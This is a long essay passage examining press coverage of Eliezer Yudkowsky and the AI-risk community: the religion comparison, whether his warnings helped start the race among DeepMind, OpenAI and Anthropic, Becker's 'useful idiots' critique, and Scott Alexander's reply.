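Metz told Davis that his job is to explain the subject to laypeople. He said he combines information from many people into one article, and they won't agree with every word, just as Google doesn't agree with every word of an article about Google. He also pointed out that members of the community themselves compare it to a religion, sometimes in stronger terms than his. Davis had made a similar comparison in a 2005 diary entry, when he was 17, writing that dreams of a technological utopia were "a lot like religious stories of salvation", only more plausible.

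Metz's main argument is that nobody knows how to get from today's systems to a machine that could destroy humanity, yet some people claim it will happen in a year or two. In the audio commentary that accompanied his article, he therefore called the forecast that AI would soon match the human brain "an argument based on faith".

Davis objected that an uncertain argument is different from a leap of faith. He mentioned METR, an organisation that tests AI models on tasks and records how long each task would take a person. The length of the tasks that models could complete was then doubling about every seven months. Metz replied that trend lines sometimes slow down or stop, and that METR had also found AI tools slowing programmers down. These were reasonable points in August 2025, but this trend did not stop. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.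 Either way, the disagreement was now about measurements rather than faith. Davis told Metz that it "would have been great" if Metz had put his remark about trend lines in the article.

Another problem with Metz's argument is that it applies only to people who say that dangerous AI is coming very soon, and one can believe AI is dangerous without expecting the danger soon. Davis named several people in or near the community who doubt the short forecasts, including the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expects today's language models to level off and a more brain-like kind of AI to overtake them, and Taylor, who wrote an essay called "The AI Timelines Scam" in 2019. Yudkowsky was making his case long before there were any language models to extrapolate from.

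Davis also raised the example of Hinton, who puts the danger above 50% and, Davis said, clearly didn't get that idea from Harry Potter fan fiction. Metz answered that in his coverage he had challenged much of what Hinton said, and that many of Hinton's own students disagree with him. This shows that experts are divided, but it doesn't explain why the belief is religious when a rationalist holds it if Hinton can hold it for his own reasons. Metz's better reply was that a community had "driven a lot of what is happening" and that readers needed to know about it, which is true whether or not Hinton belongs to it.

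A reader who commented on the interview pointed out that rationalists tend to have a low opinion of religion, so they take "near-religious" to mean that a belief has no evidence behind it. Many New York Times readers are religious, and to them it might only suggest that the concern is about the end of the world, makes heavy moral demands and holds a community together. On that reading the word is mostly accurate. But "an argument based on faith" is much harder to read so kindly, because it comes straight after a remark that there is no hard evidence.

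### Why Yudkowsky and not Kurzweil?

Davis raised his most interesting objection in an email of 20 August 2025. By then Metz was writing a book, which Davis understood to be about how a little-known internet ideology had driven the people behind DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Davis asked him why such a book would be about Yudkowsky rather than Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who wrote *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

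Davis argued that if these ideas spread because they resemble religion, the version most like a religion should have spread best. Kurzweil's writing about the singularity fits the "techno-religion" label much better than Yudkowsky's does, yet it "didn't catch on in the same way". In 2012 Kurzweil's Singularity University bought the name of an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from Yudkowsky's institute, and according to Davis nobody has heard of the summit since. Davis thought Yudkowsky's ideas caught on because the Sequences taught a way of reasoning that people trained in science and technology recognised as sound, while talk of immortality and nanotechnology had no such credibility with them. He did not think Yudkowsky was much more charismatic than Kurzweil.

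The comparison is evidence against religion as a complete explanation, but it is weaker evidence for Davis's own explanation, because two cases can differ in many ways. Yudkowsky had an institute, a busy website and a network of people who met in person and sometimes lived together. His message was also a warning, which gives believers something urgent to do, while people who expect a happy singularity can wait for it.

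Vassar, who was on Davis's side in most of the argument, gave an explanation closer to this last one. In October he told Metz that Kurzweil had once been the big name and that his predictions had since proved correct, while Yudkowsky's reputation had risen much faster without a similar record. Vassar borrowed the investing terms "alpha," the return an investor earns by skill, and "beta," the return that comes from a rising market. He guessed that the growing market for doom had done more for Yudkowsky than correct forecasts could have. He didn't list Kurzweil's successes, so the comparison is only an impression. Still, Vassar once ran Yudkowsky's institute, and his explanation fits Metz's account at least as well as it fits Davis's.

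Metz replied to the email the next morning. He said that Davis had explained his position well and that he wanted to explain it to others, but that other people held positions also worth representing. He suggested that they all meet to talk. He did not mention Kurzweil.

In October, Metz suggested that Yudkowsky had set out to build a movement. His evidence was the plan on SL4 for a book to attract the people Yudkowsky needed. That book later became the Sequences. The essays were mostly about reasoning, not extinction, and LessWrong at first banned discussion of existential risk. When the ban ended, everyone began discussing it. Metz asked whether this was because they were already following Yudkowsky. "I think so," said Davis, and Taylor agreed.

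Taylor saw nothing sinister in it. In her account, Yudkowsky kept meeting people who made elementary mistakes when he talked about AI, and he wanted at least twenty who wouldn't. He thought teaching people to think better would let him have a reasonable conversation, and he expected good thinkers to agree with him. Metz asked what would follow if Yudkowsky had simply been proselytising. The facts fit both descriptions. They explain why Yudkowsky gained a following and Kurzweil didn't, which makes them the best part of Metz's case. But teachers and political organisers also recruit by offering something useful first.

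### Where the comparison breaks down

Metz asked the others where the analogy with religion fails. Taylor compared the rationalists with the Mormons, who also have beliefs about space and the future of humanity. In her view, the Mormons call themselves a religion partly because they don't want to defend those beliefs in academic debate, while the rationalists say their case stands up even for someone who takes nothing on faith. Her comparison is unfair to the many religious thinkers who do argue for their beliefs. Davis was more careful. He said you can compare the group to a religion socially and psychologically, but you can also read its central text and check whether it appeals to reasoning and experiments or to divine revelation.

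Metz answered that many people who read the Sequences are surprised to find them "almost mystical in places" and to see readers argue about what they mean. Taylor conceded that there are mystical passages, and Davis conceded that arguing over the meaning of a canonical text is like religion. The three agreed on more than the tone of the conversation suggests, but they disagreed about whether the likeness to religion gives a reader any reason to doubt the argument about AI.

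An exchange about a falling brick shows the disagreement most clearly. Metz said there was a definite chance that a falling brick would kill him when he left the house that day, and asked how likely it was that AI would. Taylor gave a rough estimate: if superintelligence arrives on a random day in the next hundred years, the chance that it arrives on any given day is about 1 in 36,500. To get the chance of dying, she would multiply this by the probability that a superintelligence kills people once it exists, which she called "arguably high".

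Metz objected that bricks exist and that this AI may not. Davis replied that a brick falling just as Metz steps outside is hypothetical too. He wanted Metz to judge both on one scale of probability, with very strange events rated very low. Davis is right that a thing can be dangerous before it exists, which is why people plan for floods. But Metz had noticed a real difference, because people can count deaths from falling bricks, and that makes the probability for bricks a lot more trustworthy. Taylor simply assumed that superintelligence would arrive within a century, and she admitted that spreading the probability of its arrival evenly over that period was "not exactly right".

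Metz also asked why the community pushes some people to extremes, and mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder convicted of fraud, and the Zizians, a violent offshoot of the rationalists. Taylor recalled that in about 2016 and 2017 people around her talked of a special mission to save the world that almost nobody else could carry out. One of two leading figures, she could not remember which, told her that humanity would have no chance without Yudkowsky. This is one person's memory from years later, but if it is accurate, some insiders held an extreme form of the lone-warner story well before the newspapers took it up. Vassar gave Yudkowsky a smaller role, saying there was "not much" in his message that Bostrom hadn't been saying in a more academic way three or four years earlier.

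Metz was less convincing in these conversations on whether the belief drives behaviour. In August he told Davis that he could tell what people were going to do from how close they were to the ideology. When Davis asked him in October what he had seen, Metz replied only that they looked at the world through different lenses. He later mentioned that Amodei was about the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to donate part of one's income, and that Amodei now says he is not an effective altruist. That is evidence of an old connection, but not of what Amodei will do.

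### The book Metz was preparing

Metz told Davis that "the book is different" from his newspaper articles. Davis feared that Metz would write only about "weird people forming a doomsday cult" who pull the strings in Silicon Valley. Davis said that this part of the story was true, but that doomsday was also real. Metz then asked several times why the community had become a "doomsday cult," and Vassar protested that Metz was discarding all of Davis's caveats. Metz assured Davis that the book would not misrepresent his views, but said it would not be written solely from Davis's point of view.

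In October 2025, Metz had no publication date for a second book. His Penguin Random House author page describes *Genius Makers* as his first book and lists no other. Until a second one appears, the conversations with Davis are the best guide to what it might contain.

Metz has continued the theme in his newspaper work. New Savanna's *Building a machine God* (2026) quotes an article of 26 May 2026 in which Metz reports how people at the centre of the AI industry dismissed Pope Leo's warnings. The article's main figure is Jeremy Nixon, a co-founder of A.G.I. House, a shared house for programmers in San Francisco. Nixon says he has met a generation of scientists who turned from traditional religion to technology. His own company is trying to automate the creation of AI, so the believers in this article are people who build AI.

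### The preacher who founded a field

Ten days before Roose's profile of Yudkowsky appeared in the Times on 12 September 2025, Metz emailed Davis to say that he was writing one for the same paper and to ask for help with checking facts. Davis suspected that Yudkowsky was willing to talk to Roose but not to Metz, whom many rationalists distrust because of his earlier reporting on the blogger Scott Alexander. When Davis asked about it, Metz said "No comment". Roose had already been meeting Yudkowsky for months, so the paper may not have reassigned the story from Metz to him. But if Davis is right, Yudkowsky had some say in who profiled him.

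In the version of the profile that DT Next reprinted, Roose reports that Yudkowsky at first refused to be profiled because he thinks rational people should care about ideas and not personalities. He eventually agreed, partly because he hoped his fears would persuade others to join him. That was sensible for someone with a book to promote, but it meant accepting a kind of journalism he considered a distraction from the argument.

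The profile opens with Yudkowsky's estimate of a 99.5% chance that AI will kill Roose, who jokes that he "didn't take it personally". This immediately presents Yudkowsky as extreme and Roose as relaxed about it. In the next paragraph, Roose calls Yudkowsky "Silicon Valley's version of a doomsday preacher" and says he tells "anyone who will listen" that powerful AI will end in disaster. "Anyone who will listen" usually describes the audience of someone few people want to hear.

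Roose then says that some people dismiss Yudkowsky as an extremist or a crank, but that his influence on the industry is undeniable, and he mentions AI safety as a field Yudkowsky "more or less invented". This fits badly with the description of him as a preacher, because the founder of a research field gives people problems to work on and methods for checking the answers, rather than asking them to believe him. Roose says little about the field itself. He explains in a sentence or two why a cleverer machine need not be kinder and why almost any goal could lead it to harm people, but he doesn't describe any of MIRI's research. He mentions Bostrom only for the paper clips, and quotes Ben Goertzel only on what the young Yudkowsky believed about AGI and about himself. Readers therefore can't judge from the profile whether Yudkowsky deserves the credit, and they are likely to remember him as a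 preacher.

The personal details strengthen that impression. Before his book tour, Yudkowsky shaved his beard down from its "rabbinical length" and exchanged a golden top hat for a newsboy cap, which he called "a result of observer feedback". Roose mentions a 1.8-million-word fantasy work with a sadomasochistic theme, which also contains Yudkowsky's views on decision theory, and an erotic novel that he removed from Amazon to avoid putting off new readers. These details are funny, and Yudkowsky supplied some of the jokes himself, but they have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. They do show that he was working on his image, which is relevant because he wanted to keep personality out of the discussion.

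Roose does put serious objections to him. Each gets a short, quotable answer:

- Roose asked whether research into the inner workings of AI models had made him more hopeful. Yudkowsky replied that nobody would ask a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed his mind about rocks falling off cliffs.
- Roose asked about the cures and tutors that a shutdown would delay. Yudkowsky accepted that AI could help with both, and asked whether that was "worth exterminating all life on Earth".
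- Roose asked whether he feared that followers might turn to violence. Yudkowsky said that humanity was more likely to die of doing too little than too much.

The first answer assumes what Roose was questioning, since nobody has observed a superintelligence the way anyone can observe a falling rock. The second is persuasive only if extinction is nearly certain. Someone who shares Roose's estimate would have to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against cures that might save many lives. Yudkowsky has written about his reasons at great length, so the answers are short largely because a newspaper profile has room for a vivid comparison but not for the argument behind it.

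Near the end, Roose gives his own odds of 5 to 10%, a "vibes-based" figure that he says makes him "a tame moderate by comparison". Few people would board an aircraft with a 5% risk of crashing, but his figure seems moderate because the reader has had 99.5% in mind since the first line. Roose also reports that Yudkowsky now objects to such figures. Yudkowsky complained that people used to exchange forecasts of when AI would arrive as if they were star signs, and now do the same with the probability of everyone dying. "Stop making up these numbers," he said. The profile itself opens with such a number, but Roose says that the way Yudkowsky talks about doom has changed, which probably explains the contradiction.

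Roose is not persuaded by the more extreme parts of the argument, and he sees essentially no chance that governments will stop AI by treaty. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares may deserve "some credit for putting their cards on the table", which praises their candour but stops well short of saying that they are right. Unlike Metz, Roose tells readers what he believes about the danger and roughly how strongly, so they can allow for his opinion.

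### Szilard as a model for both sides

Roose also asked why Yudkowsky didn't pay more attention to present harms, such as job losses and chatbots drawing users into delusions. Yudkowsky answered with the example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction behind the atomic bomb. He said it would have been absurd to tell Szilard to spend all his time on the Radium Girls, factory workers of the 1920s who developed radiation poisoning from painting watch dials.

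The comparison is fair as a point about priorities, since a person who foresees a much larger danger may be right to concentrate on it. But readers know that Szilard was right, because the bomb worked. Comparing Yudkowsky to him is flattering and presupposes that Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, which is the question in dispute.

Yudkowsky and Dario Amodei use Szilard to support opposite policies. In *The AGI Chronicles*, Roose's October 2026 book on the AI race, Szilard appears as the scientific hero of Amodei, who is building the technology that Yudkowsky wants to ban. Roose explained the connection in CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI*. Szilard first tried to keep the chain reaction secret. When that failed, he joined the Manhattan Project and urged the US government to build the bomb before the Nazis could. Amodei draws the lesson that the right people must build the technology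 first.

### The religious language spreads to the builders

Roose had written about believers before. As Sun recalls in a podcast conversation with him about "cult industries", his first book came from his time as a student at Liberty University, an evangelical college, where he had transferred from Brown. That may be why his doomsday preacher is more sympathetic than the label suggests. When he began *The AGI Chronicles*, Roose wrote on his newsletter's *About* page that without a record nobody would know how it all happened, or "who saw it coming first", a description that could fit someone other than Yudkowsky.

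By 2026 writers were applying the religious comparison to the whole industry. Here & Now's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) applies it to the race to build AGI, and Roose's new podcast is called "Machine Gods". Epstein, the chaplain in Metz's article, had already made the wider comparison in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. There he recalls that his teacher, the atheist rabbi Sherwin Wine, liked to say that God does not exist but that he had never ruled out a future one. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), the philosopher Émile P. Torres goes further, seeing the "doomers" who fear AI and the "accelerationists" who want it built as fast as possible as members of one futuristic faith who disagree about how the world will end.

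This wider version answers part of Davis's complaint, because it includes people with hopes like Kurzweil's. It also makes the comparison less useful for explaining Yudkowsky. If the same faith can lead one person to build superintelligence and another to demand a ban on it, the faith cannot explain why they disagree, and a writer still has to look at their arguments.

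## The warner as a cause of the AI race

Yudkowsky has spent more than twenty years trying to keep superintelligence from killing everyone, and several of the people now trying to build it started out as his readers. Some critics conclude that his warnings drew ambitious people into AI and helped start the race he fears. Others conclude that they give the industry free advertising, because warning that a product might end the world makes it sound very powerful.

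Both criticisms portray him as unwittingly helping the companies he wants to shut down, but the critics disagree about the danger. Those who blame him for the race tend to think the danger is real, which is why they object to his role, while those who call the warnings advertising tend to think it is imaginary or greatly exaggerated.

### A figure from Greek tragedy

In its *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the news site Transformer sympathetically presents Yudkowsky as a cause of the AI race. The reviewer compares him to a figure from Greek tragedy. He turned from building AGI to warning against it, but his warnings about its power proved "not just alarming, but intoxicating". Greg Brockman read him avidly and went on to co-found OpenAI. Dario Amodei, an early follower of the rationalists and effective altruists, co-founded Anthropic. Shane Legg, a "longtime devotee",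 co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis, and Yudkowsky introduced the two to Peter Thiel, their first major backer.

To convince someone that AI could kill everyone, a warner first has to convince them that AI could become far more capable than people. A listener can believe AI could become that capable and then decide to build it himself, either for the glory or because he trusts himself more than his rivals.

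Sebastian Mallaby often encountered this attitude while writing *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Hassabis. At a launch event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, he said that every early AI lab began with people saying that they mustn't destroy humanity. He had meant to be tactful about comparing AI to the atomic bomb, but the founders kept making the comparison themselves. Sam Altman mentioned that he shares a birthday with Robert Oppenheimer. Hassabis was delighted that DeepMind's first London office stood by the pedestrian crossing where Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

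Legg is the clearest case of someone who both warned about AI and built it. Mallaby told Ferriss (2026), in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, that a talk Legg gave in 2009 "caused the foundation of DeepMind". In it Legg predicted superintelligence for 2030 and said, with an excited smile, that it might do things people couldn't control. When someone asked how to stop it, he giggled and repeated the question. Mallaby thinks people laugh at annihilation because it is too absurd to take in. Legg understood the danger well enough to lecture on it, and he co-founded DeepMind the next year.

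Transformer's reviewer ends by calling Yudkowsky a Cassandra "whose warnings were continually ignored until it was too late", a different tragedy from the one that opens the review. Many people acted on what Yudkowsky said, but not in the way he wanted. Oedipus's father would be a better match, because he abandoned his son to escape a prophecy and so helped to bring it about.

### Who got DeepMind its money?

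The introduction to Thiel is the most concrete evidence for the accusation because it involves a date, a meeting and a sum of money. Roose emphasizes it in his profile, writing in the version DT Next reprinted that Google "owes some of its AI success to Yudkowsky". He reasons that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel in 2010, Thiel became their first major investor, Google bought the company in 2014, and Hassabis now oversees Google's AI work.

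At the launch event, Mallaby told the story of the same meeting without mentioning Yudkowsky. Hassabis had heard that California had real venture capitalists, so he went to the Singularity conference in San Francisco, where the crowd was "on the borderline between visionary and weirdo". He met Thiel, a strong chess player, and told him that chess is all about the balance between the bishop and the knight, but didn't mention his company. Thiel invited him to his house the next day. Hassabis pitched the company there and came away with $2 million.

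Mallaby also gives much of the credit to Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm, Founders Fund. According to Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), a summary of the Ferriss interview, Nosek championed the investment when most people considered AI a dead end, then flew to London for board meetings. Thiel let his partners follow their convictions, so the decision to invest may have depended on Nosek at least as much as on whoever first introduced Hassabis to Thiel.

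Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, gives Yudkowsky another role in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman. According to *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*, a review of the book in the Washington Free Beacon, she brings Yudkowsky in at the very start as the man predicting that everyone will die. The reviewer describes Thiel as a mentor to both Yudkowsky and Altman. On this reading, Thiel's long interest in both men matters more than a single introduction.

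These accounts are compatible. Yudkowsky could have made the introduction, Hassabis could have charmed Thiel with chess, and Nosek could have pushed the deal through. Writers tend to give the most credit to the people they are writing about. Roose was profiling Yudkowsky, while Mallaby treats Hassabis as a hero, as Metz does in *Genius Makers*.

Yudkowsky belongs in the story even without a part in the conversation with Thiel, because his institute ran the Singularity Summit, where Hassabis found his investor. Thiel was already a major donor to the institute, and an old press report on Chess Daily News names him as a principal backer of an earlier summit that drew more than 700 scientists and technology leaders. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had spent years bringing together people who took superhuman AI seriously, some of them rich. This probably mattered more to DeepMind than who introduced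 whom.

### Would DeepMind have existed anyway?

Hassabis needed the money. Mallaby says he had "no plan B", since nobody else was crazy enough to back an AI company whose first product was clearly more than a decade away. McDowell (2026) reports a conversation at Stanford in which Hassabis recalled that he planned to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, and that investors "were quite confused".

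Hassabis didn't get his ambition from Yudkowsky, though. Mallaby says Hassabis became obsessed with AI in his teens and had already tried to put early AI into the computer games made by his first company. Thiel wasn't the only person to show interest, either. In a passage of the biography that Ferriss quotes, Mallaby describes an earlier near-miss with David Gammon, an eccentric financier who saw AGI as a search for "God's algorithm".

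A LessWrong review of Mallaby's book says that Thiel liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was contrarian, but that by late 2012 he had given up on investing more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. If AI was mainstream by then, Hassabis would probably have had an easier time finding another investor. The evidence doesn't support a precise estimate, but a delay of a few years seems about as plausible as no DeepMind at all. Meanwhile, Hinton and others were developing neural networks without any help from Yudkowsky, and Google had its own reasons to be interested. Mallaby mentions that the father of Larry Page, Google's co-founder, was an academic who had worked on early AI.

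The introduction shows that Yudkowsky helped one important company get its first serious money, but the race might have happened without him.

The investment may also have drawn Elon Musk into AI, a consequence Roose doesn't mention. Mallaby says Musk met Hassabis because Thiel had funded both of them. Musk said he was working on the most important project in the world, since people could escape to Mars if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that his AI could build its own rocket and follow them. After a long silence, Musk said he wanted to do AI too. He tried to buy DeepMind, failed, and in 2015 joined Altman in starting OpenAI as a rival to Google.

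Mallaby tells this as a funny story and has probably tidied it up. But if it is roughly true, Hassabis was warning about something he was building himself, and his warning is the best example of one that made the listener want to build what he had just learned to fear.

### What Altman wrote about Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT, Altman wrote about Yudkowsky on Twitter: "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else." He added that Yudkowsky had "certainly" got many of them interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when AGI was far outside what respectable people would discuss, and "was critical in the decision to start openai, etc." The newsletter Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted With Panicked AI* (2023) reproduces the post.

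People who repeat the post usually choose one part of it:

- Roose quotes the word "critical" and mentions Altman's suggestion that Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. He leaves out the line about accelerating AGI, so Altman seems to be paying a compliment.
- Transformer's reviewer quotes only the line about acceleration and says that Altman was "twisting the knife".
- Henry Farrell, reviewing Adam Becker's book, says that Altman "thinks" Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize, as if there were no joke in it.

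The tone of Altman's post is hard to judge. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), an article on an Indian blog, says that he seemed to be rubbing salt in a wound and that the post could be read as trolling. The wound was the creation of OpenAI, and Yudkowsky said on a podcast later that month that after it happened he had cried alone late at night and thought, "Oh, so this is what humanity will elect to do." A few days after the podcast, Altman published a photograph of himself with Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes. Smoking Robot took this as a further move in a feud and suspected that the photograph might not be real.

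But Altman also wants AGI to arrive. In December 2022 he had written that its benefits could be so amazing that they would be worth the "scary moments" along the way. Someone who believes that can sincerely thank a man for speeding up AGI while knowing that the thanks will hurt. We can't judge from the post's tone whether its claims are true, since people often tease each other with true statements.

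Altman says that Yudkowsky influenced the decision to start OpenAI, and there is little reason to doubt him, since he helped make that decision. Any influence on Altman himself must have come through writing or through other people, because Yudkowsky wrote in December 2022 that, as far as he could remember, they had never met.

"Critical" is a much bigger claim, and the post gives no details to support it. Altman was recalling a decision from more than seven years earlier, and he was speaking for a group that included Musk, who had his own motives, including his failure to buy DeepMind and his distrust of Google. Altman also had something to gain, since the post makes his company's best-known critic partly responsible for it. In an interview on Keen On America, Hagey describes Altman as an exceptional salesman whose great talent is convincing others of his vision.

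Altman objected to Hagey's book, complaining of "the warping of history that comes when one person gets imputed onto a company", as quoted by the Washington Free Beacon. He was talking about himself, but his complaint is an equally good reason to be cautious about the idea that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to accelerate AGI.

Some people close to AI safety accuse the whole field of causing the race. In the comments on *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, one forum user writes, "Counterfactuals and uncertainties aside, the AI Safety community has created the AGI race." But the accusation depends largely on those counterfactuals. Altman's post and the Thiel introduction show that Yudkowsky influenced two of the main competitors, but they don't show when the race would have begun without him or whether its leaders would have worried about safety at all.

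### Adam Becker's "useful idiots"

Becker thinks that Yudkowsky helps the industry in another way. His Atlantic review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is titled "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". A useful idiot is someone who sincerely serves a cause without understanding whose it is. On this view, Yudkowsky and Soares attack the AI companies but repeat the companies' most valuable claim, that they are close to building something with almost unlimited power. An investor or a government official may remember that claim but forget the warning about extinction.

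Becker makes a broader case in *More Everything Forever*, which Farrell (2025) summarizes approvingly in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*. Becker begins with Yudkowsky's hopes. Yudkowsky looks forward to perfect health and immortality, and says that anyone who imagines a future worse than "mansions with robotic servants for everyone" isn't being ambitious enough. In Becker's view, these hopes and his fear of AI belong to one "ideology of technological salvation". Its followers believe that if they align the AI and avoid the apocalypse, technology will take care of everything else. Becker thinks this lets them wish away hard political problems, which people can only face by accepting that energy, time and resources are limited.

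A man who wants to ban superintelligence could still make its builders look good because he agrees with them about what AI will be able to do and disagrees only about how it will end. Farrell adds that combining grand hopes with alarm lets companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic claim to be both creating a better future and protecting people from a worse one. The companies also hold nearly all the data about what the newest systems can do, so outsiders often have to argue on the companies' terms. Farrell cites research by Ilan Strauss and others suggesting that papers from Google DeepMind alone get more citations than those of the four most influential universities combined.

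The belief has also affected policy. Farrell concludes from off-the-record conversations that the Biden administration's bet on AGI was the main reason the United States denied China the most advanced chips. Such a policy helps American AI companies by holding back their Chinese competitors, but American chip makers lose some customers.

Farrell is gentler than the title of Becker's Atlantic piece. He says the extraordinary visions of the future are not inherently stupid, and that the great majority of the people who hold them are probably no more hypocritical than anyone else. He even suggests the visions may have been necessary. The sociologist Max Weber argued that Calvinists worked and saved because they feared damnation, and that their savings helped start modern capitalism. In the same way, dreams of immortality and fears of extinction might have persuaded people to pay for AI models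 that would otherwise have looked too speculative. "Perhaps not," Farrell adds. This is close to Transformer's idea of an intoxicating warning, except that Farrell credits a whole community and leaves the question open.

Becker's argument depends heavily on whether the danger is real. If a doctor warns that a new drug is strong enough to kill, some people will want it more, but nobody would call her a useful idiot if patients were dying. To justify calling Yudkowsky and Soares useful idiots, Becker has to show that they are wrong about AI, not just that the companies benefit from what they say.

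He and his friend Dave Karpf, who studies the internet and politics, made some attempt at this in a recorded conversation. Their main objection, as Karpf summarises it in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, is that Yudkowsky and Soares never properly define intelligence, although their whole case rests on it. This is a serious complaint because it isn't obvious that one quantity called intelligence can grow without limit and turn into power over the world. Much of the rest of his summary is ridicule, including a comparison of the rationalists to Scientologists.

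The phrase "fancy autocomplete" in Karpf's title is out of date. Mallaby told Ferriss in 2026 that Mythos, a model from Anthropic, could break into almost any computer system, from web browsers to bank accounts. Such a model is still far less dangerous than a machine that kills everyone, but it makes it harder to argue that people who warn about powerful AI are simply advertising something that doesn't work.

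### Scott Alexander's reply

By autumn 2026 the heads of AI companies were giving warnings of their own and calling for a slower pace, and some commentators decided that it was all a trick. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published his answer on 15 October. He describes three versions of the accusation:

- Companies advertise their product by calling it dangerous. If AI is smart enough to kill all humans, it must be smart enough to help with office work.
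- They talk about extinction to draw attention away from present harms such as plagiarism and water use.
- They want rules so strict that only a few large, well-connected companies may build AI. Alexander says this version is the most popular.

Alexander calls all three "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

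For the outsiders, he cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. He also names people who gave up or risked money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives".

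This is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the worry. It is weaker evidence that outsiders are "just as concerned", because Alexander gives no matching survey of company staff. He also says that Geoffrey Hinton quit a job at Google to warn people, then says that neither Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. This slip does little to weaken his argument, because someone who leaves Google to criticise AI is unlikely to be marketing for Google.

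Grace and several of the people who left the companies come from the same community as Yudkowsky. A critic like Becker could make the better objection that, although they don't depend on the companies for money, they may have got their ideas from the same essays. The academics in the survey are more independent, though by 2024 they had also seen a year of headlines about extinction.

Alexander's evidence about Amodei is harder to dismiss. On 27 October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the tech industry, Amodei discussed strategy with Yudkowsky and others. The record runs to 62 pages. In July 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he mainly worked on safety. He also said he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety in a hurry to build AI first, and that he hoped to persuade them to cooperate. It is implausible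 that he invented this belief in 2013 to raise the share price of a company he founded years later.

The AI researcher David Krueger agrees with Alexander. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the story of a "corporate PR stunt" is "demonstrably false", because the concerns are decades older than OpenAI and Anthropic (testimony on openparliament.ca). He allowed that company leaders may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, but he thinks they are mostly frightened of what they are building and want someone to step in.

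Yudkowsky and Soares complain that Amodei says too little about the danger of AI. In "Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent?", a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they credit him with admitting that AI is dangerous. But they object that he compared it in testimony to Congress to cars and airplanes, which can be lethal if badly designed or misused, even though he puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25%. He also told Congress that safety standards should ideally encourage innovation and not slow progress. Testimony this mild was a poor way to advertise AI by frightening people, but it suited a company that wanted to keep building it.

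### Sincere people can still be useful

Alexander's argument works against anyone who thinks the companies invented the danger. It is much weaker against Becker, whose charge doesn't require a plot. A useful idiot is sincere by definition, so evidence that Amodei has believed in the danger since 2013 doesn't rule out that his belief is good for business. A long-held belief also doesn't explain why a company talks about the danger at a particular moment or asks for one kind of regulation over another.

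Alexander's claim that the plots would be dumb comes closer to answering Becker. If telling people that your product could kill them is a bad way to sell it, then the warnings aren't much use to the industry, whether or not anyone planned them. The Mythos episode offers some support. Mallaby says that the Trump administration came into office wanting to leave AI alone, but once it understood what the model could do, it effectively took over Anthropic's decision about who would get access and when. Few companies would want their advertising to lead to that. Yet Mallaby also told Ferriss that when a government restricts the supply of a model, its price might go up, and he expects investors to be all right.

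Alexander's best evidence also supports the people who blame the warnings for the AI race. Amodei met Yudkowsky in 2013 to discuss how to keep AI from destroying humanity. In 2017, at OpenAI, Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed that the AI labs form a coalition to avoid a catastrophic arms race. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Hedley remembers that Brockman, an avid reader of Yudkowsky, kept asking how they could raise more money and win. Amodei lost most of his arguments with Brockman, left, and co-founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main competitors.

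## Was Yudkowsky first, alone, ignored and right?

Critics who blame Yudkowsky for the AI race and critics who call him an unwitting advertiser both tend to treat the warning as his. Dated texts show that other people gave it long before he did. They also show who joined him in giving it and who listened, so readers can already check the lone-warner story's claims that he was first, alone and ignored, but not yet its claim that he is right.

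### Earlier warnings

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler proposed "war to the death" against machines before they could replace people. Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running Yudkowsky's institute, traced the main ideas about AI as a catastrophe from Butler to 1993 in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). He concluded that they did not appear "all at once in the minds of a Few Great Men", and told a sceptical reader that this kind of history could reduce "unwarranted hero worship".

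Alan Turing, the British mathematician and codebreaker, took up Butler's idea on BBC radio. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and wrote, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control." He expected opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. Unlike Yudkowsky, he did not argue that machines in control would kill everyone, or ask how to give them the right goals.

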